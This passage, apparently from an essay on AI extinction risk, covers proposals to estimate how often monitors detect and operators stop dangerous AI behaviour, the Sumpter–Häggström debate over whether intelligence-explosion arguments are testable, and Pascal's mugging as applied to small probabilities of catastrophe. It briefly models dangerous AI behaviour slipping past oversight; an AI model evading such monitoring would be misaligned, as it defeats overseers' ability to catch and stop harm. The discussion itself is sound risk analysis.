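Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose working on smaller, testable questions. They accept that a single probability of extinction can be informative if it comes with a time horizon, a precise outcome and clear assumptions. But they would rather estimate, for instance, how likely people are to detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and, having detected it, to stop it. If monitors catch 90% of cases in time and operators stop 80% of those, 28% of all cases still get through.

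Experiments could narrow the ranges for both of those numbers. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that results for current AI systems may not apply to more capable ones, and that stopping local incidents doesn't show that people could recover from a global one. The range for the overall risk could therefore stay wide even if the ranges for some of its parts narrowed.

### Sumpter and Häggström

The applied mathematician David Sumpter took a harder line in a 2013 guest post, *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, on the blog of the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström. Sumpter imagines someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who has just seen a wheeled chariot and predicts vehicles without horses, tracks across the planet, and flying machines that drop bombs big enough to destroy cities. Their neighbours call this nonsense and suggest building a four-wheeled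 waggon for the harvest.

Sumpter sides with the neighbours, even though the predictions came true. By "nonsense" he means a model that the available data don't support, and one passing chariot is hardly any evidence about bombers. He thinks scientists make progress by testing models against data and revising them, and that nobody can do this with models of an intelligence explosion.

Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied that scientists often make claims they can't test directly. Nobody in 2013 could check a climate forecast for 2100, but researchers could test the parts it was built from, such as the greenhouse effect. He thought arguments about an intelligence explosion also had some testable parts, including the growth of computing power and the fact that nature has already produced intelligence. He admitted that climate science was far better developed.

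Häggström also took Sumpter to be saying that an intelligence explosion must be very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than, say, a robot that can walk for two minutes in a light wind. He used his own running as a counterexample. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all sixteen of his attempts. For the next one, he gave himself a 99.5% chance of completing the first 500 metres and a 97% chance of completing all 21 kilometres, even though the full race is 42 times as long.

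Sumpter replied in the comments that he had never called an explosion unlikely. The running example works because Häggström has a well-tested model of his own running, but for an intelligence explosion Sumpter could think of many plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, and had no data to estimate their parameters. He contrasted this with Charles Darwin, who spent five years sailing round the world and talked to animal breeders before he sketched a theory. Häggström ended by suggesting that they disagreed about how much a scientist may deduce from little data, and said he would allow more deduction when the question was this important.

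Sumpter's chariot example shows that a detailed prediction needs more evidence than a modest one, but the modest prediction doesn't count against the detailed one, because both can be true. People went on to build both the waggon and the bomber. His clarified position is more defensible, but it gives no probability, which amounts to a range from 0 to 1. That doesn't help a research council allocate a limited budget, and Sumpter himself used funding to explain what he meant by "nonsense". A council that gives the subject no money is still making a judgement about its probability and importance, even if it calls the subject nonsense.

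One commenter thought that science's suspicion of grand theorising had served it well because people could usually wait and see what a technology did. Waiting is a poor plan if people might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake.

Part of Sumpter's complaint is now out of date. Researchers have since measured time horizons, estimated r from data on software and compared forecasts with results, which is the loop between model and observation he asked for. His complaint still applies to the later steps of the argument, where the models go far beyond anything researchers have observed.

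### Small chances and enormous stakes

The standard way to weigh a risk is by its expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, about eight billion people, amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Some writers also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes the loss from extinction so large that preventing it seems to be the top priority at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly loss.

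A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows how expected-value reasoning can go wrong. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion lives. If you give this a probability of one in ten billion, the expected benefit is 100 lives, which is surely worth a wallet. If your probability is lower, the stranger can promise to save more people. As long as the promises grow faster than your credence falls, you should apparently hand over the wallet.

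One response to promises of enormous payoffs is to make credence fall at least as fast as the promised payoff grows, since anyone can promise a larger number. Another is to treat every probability below some limit as zero, but then the result depends on how finely a risk is divided. A 1% risk can be split into a hundred million scenarios with a probability of one in ten billion each, and a limit of one in a billion would set them all to zero.

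The possibility that you are wrong about magic gives you little reason to pay the mugger. The model-uncertainty formula also includes the chance that the promise is true if you are wrong. Even if magic exists, there is hardly any reason to think that this stranger has it and will keep the promise, and not much more reason to expect good from paying than from refusing.

Many people who worry about AI say none of this applies to them. Price argues that the mugging isn't relevant because the probabilities experts give for disaster are "very far from tiny". The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 10%, and Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. At that level, the expected harm is enormous even without counting future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, but they dispute that anyone has good grounds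 for the 1% estimate.

Tiny probabilities can also arise when one person considers how much they can reduce the risk of extinction. A donation might lower that risk by one in a billion, which in a population of eight billion would save eight lives in expectation. This calculation resembles the one in Pascal's mugging, but many small reductions in a substantial risk add up. If a million people each lowered the risk by one in a billion, it would fall by 0.1 percentage points. If a million people gave their wallets to Pascal's mugger, they would most likely achieve nothing.

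Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI. These positions are compatible if taking a risk seriously means investigating it and adopting inexpensive precautions, which require much less evidence to justify than a ban does.

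They conflict if Price's principle also decides what people are allowed to build. For AI that threatens the species, he suggests a very rough upper limit on risk equal to the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. No safety argument for a new technology could show a risk that low. If the argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw was one in a thousand, the total risk would be at least one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit.
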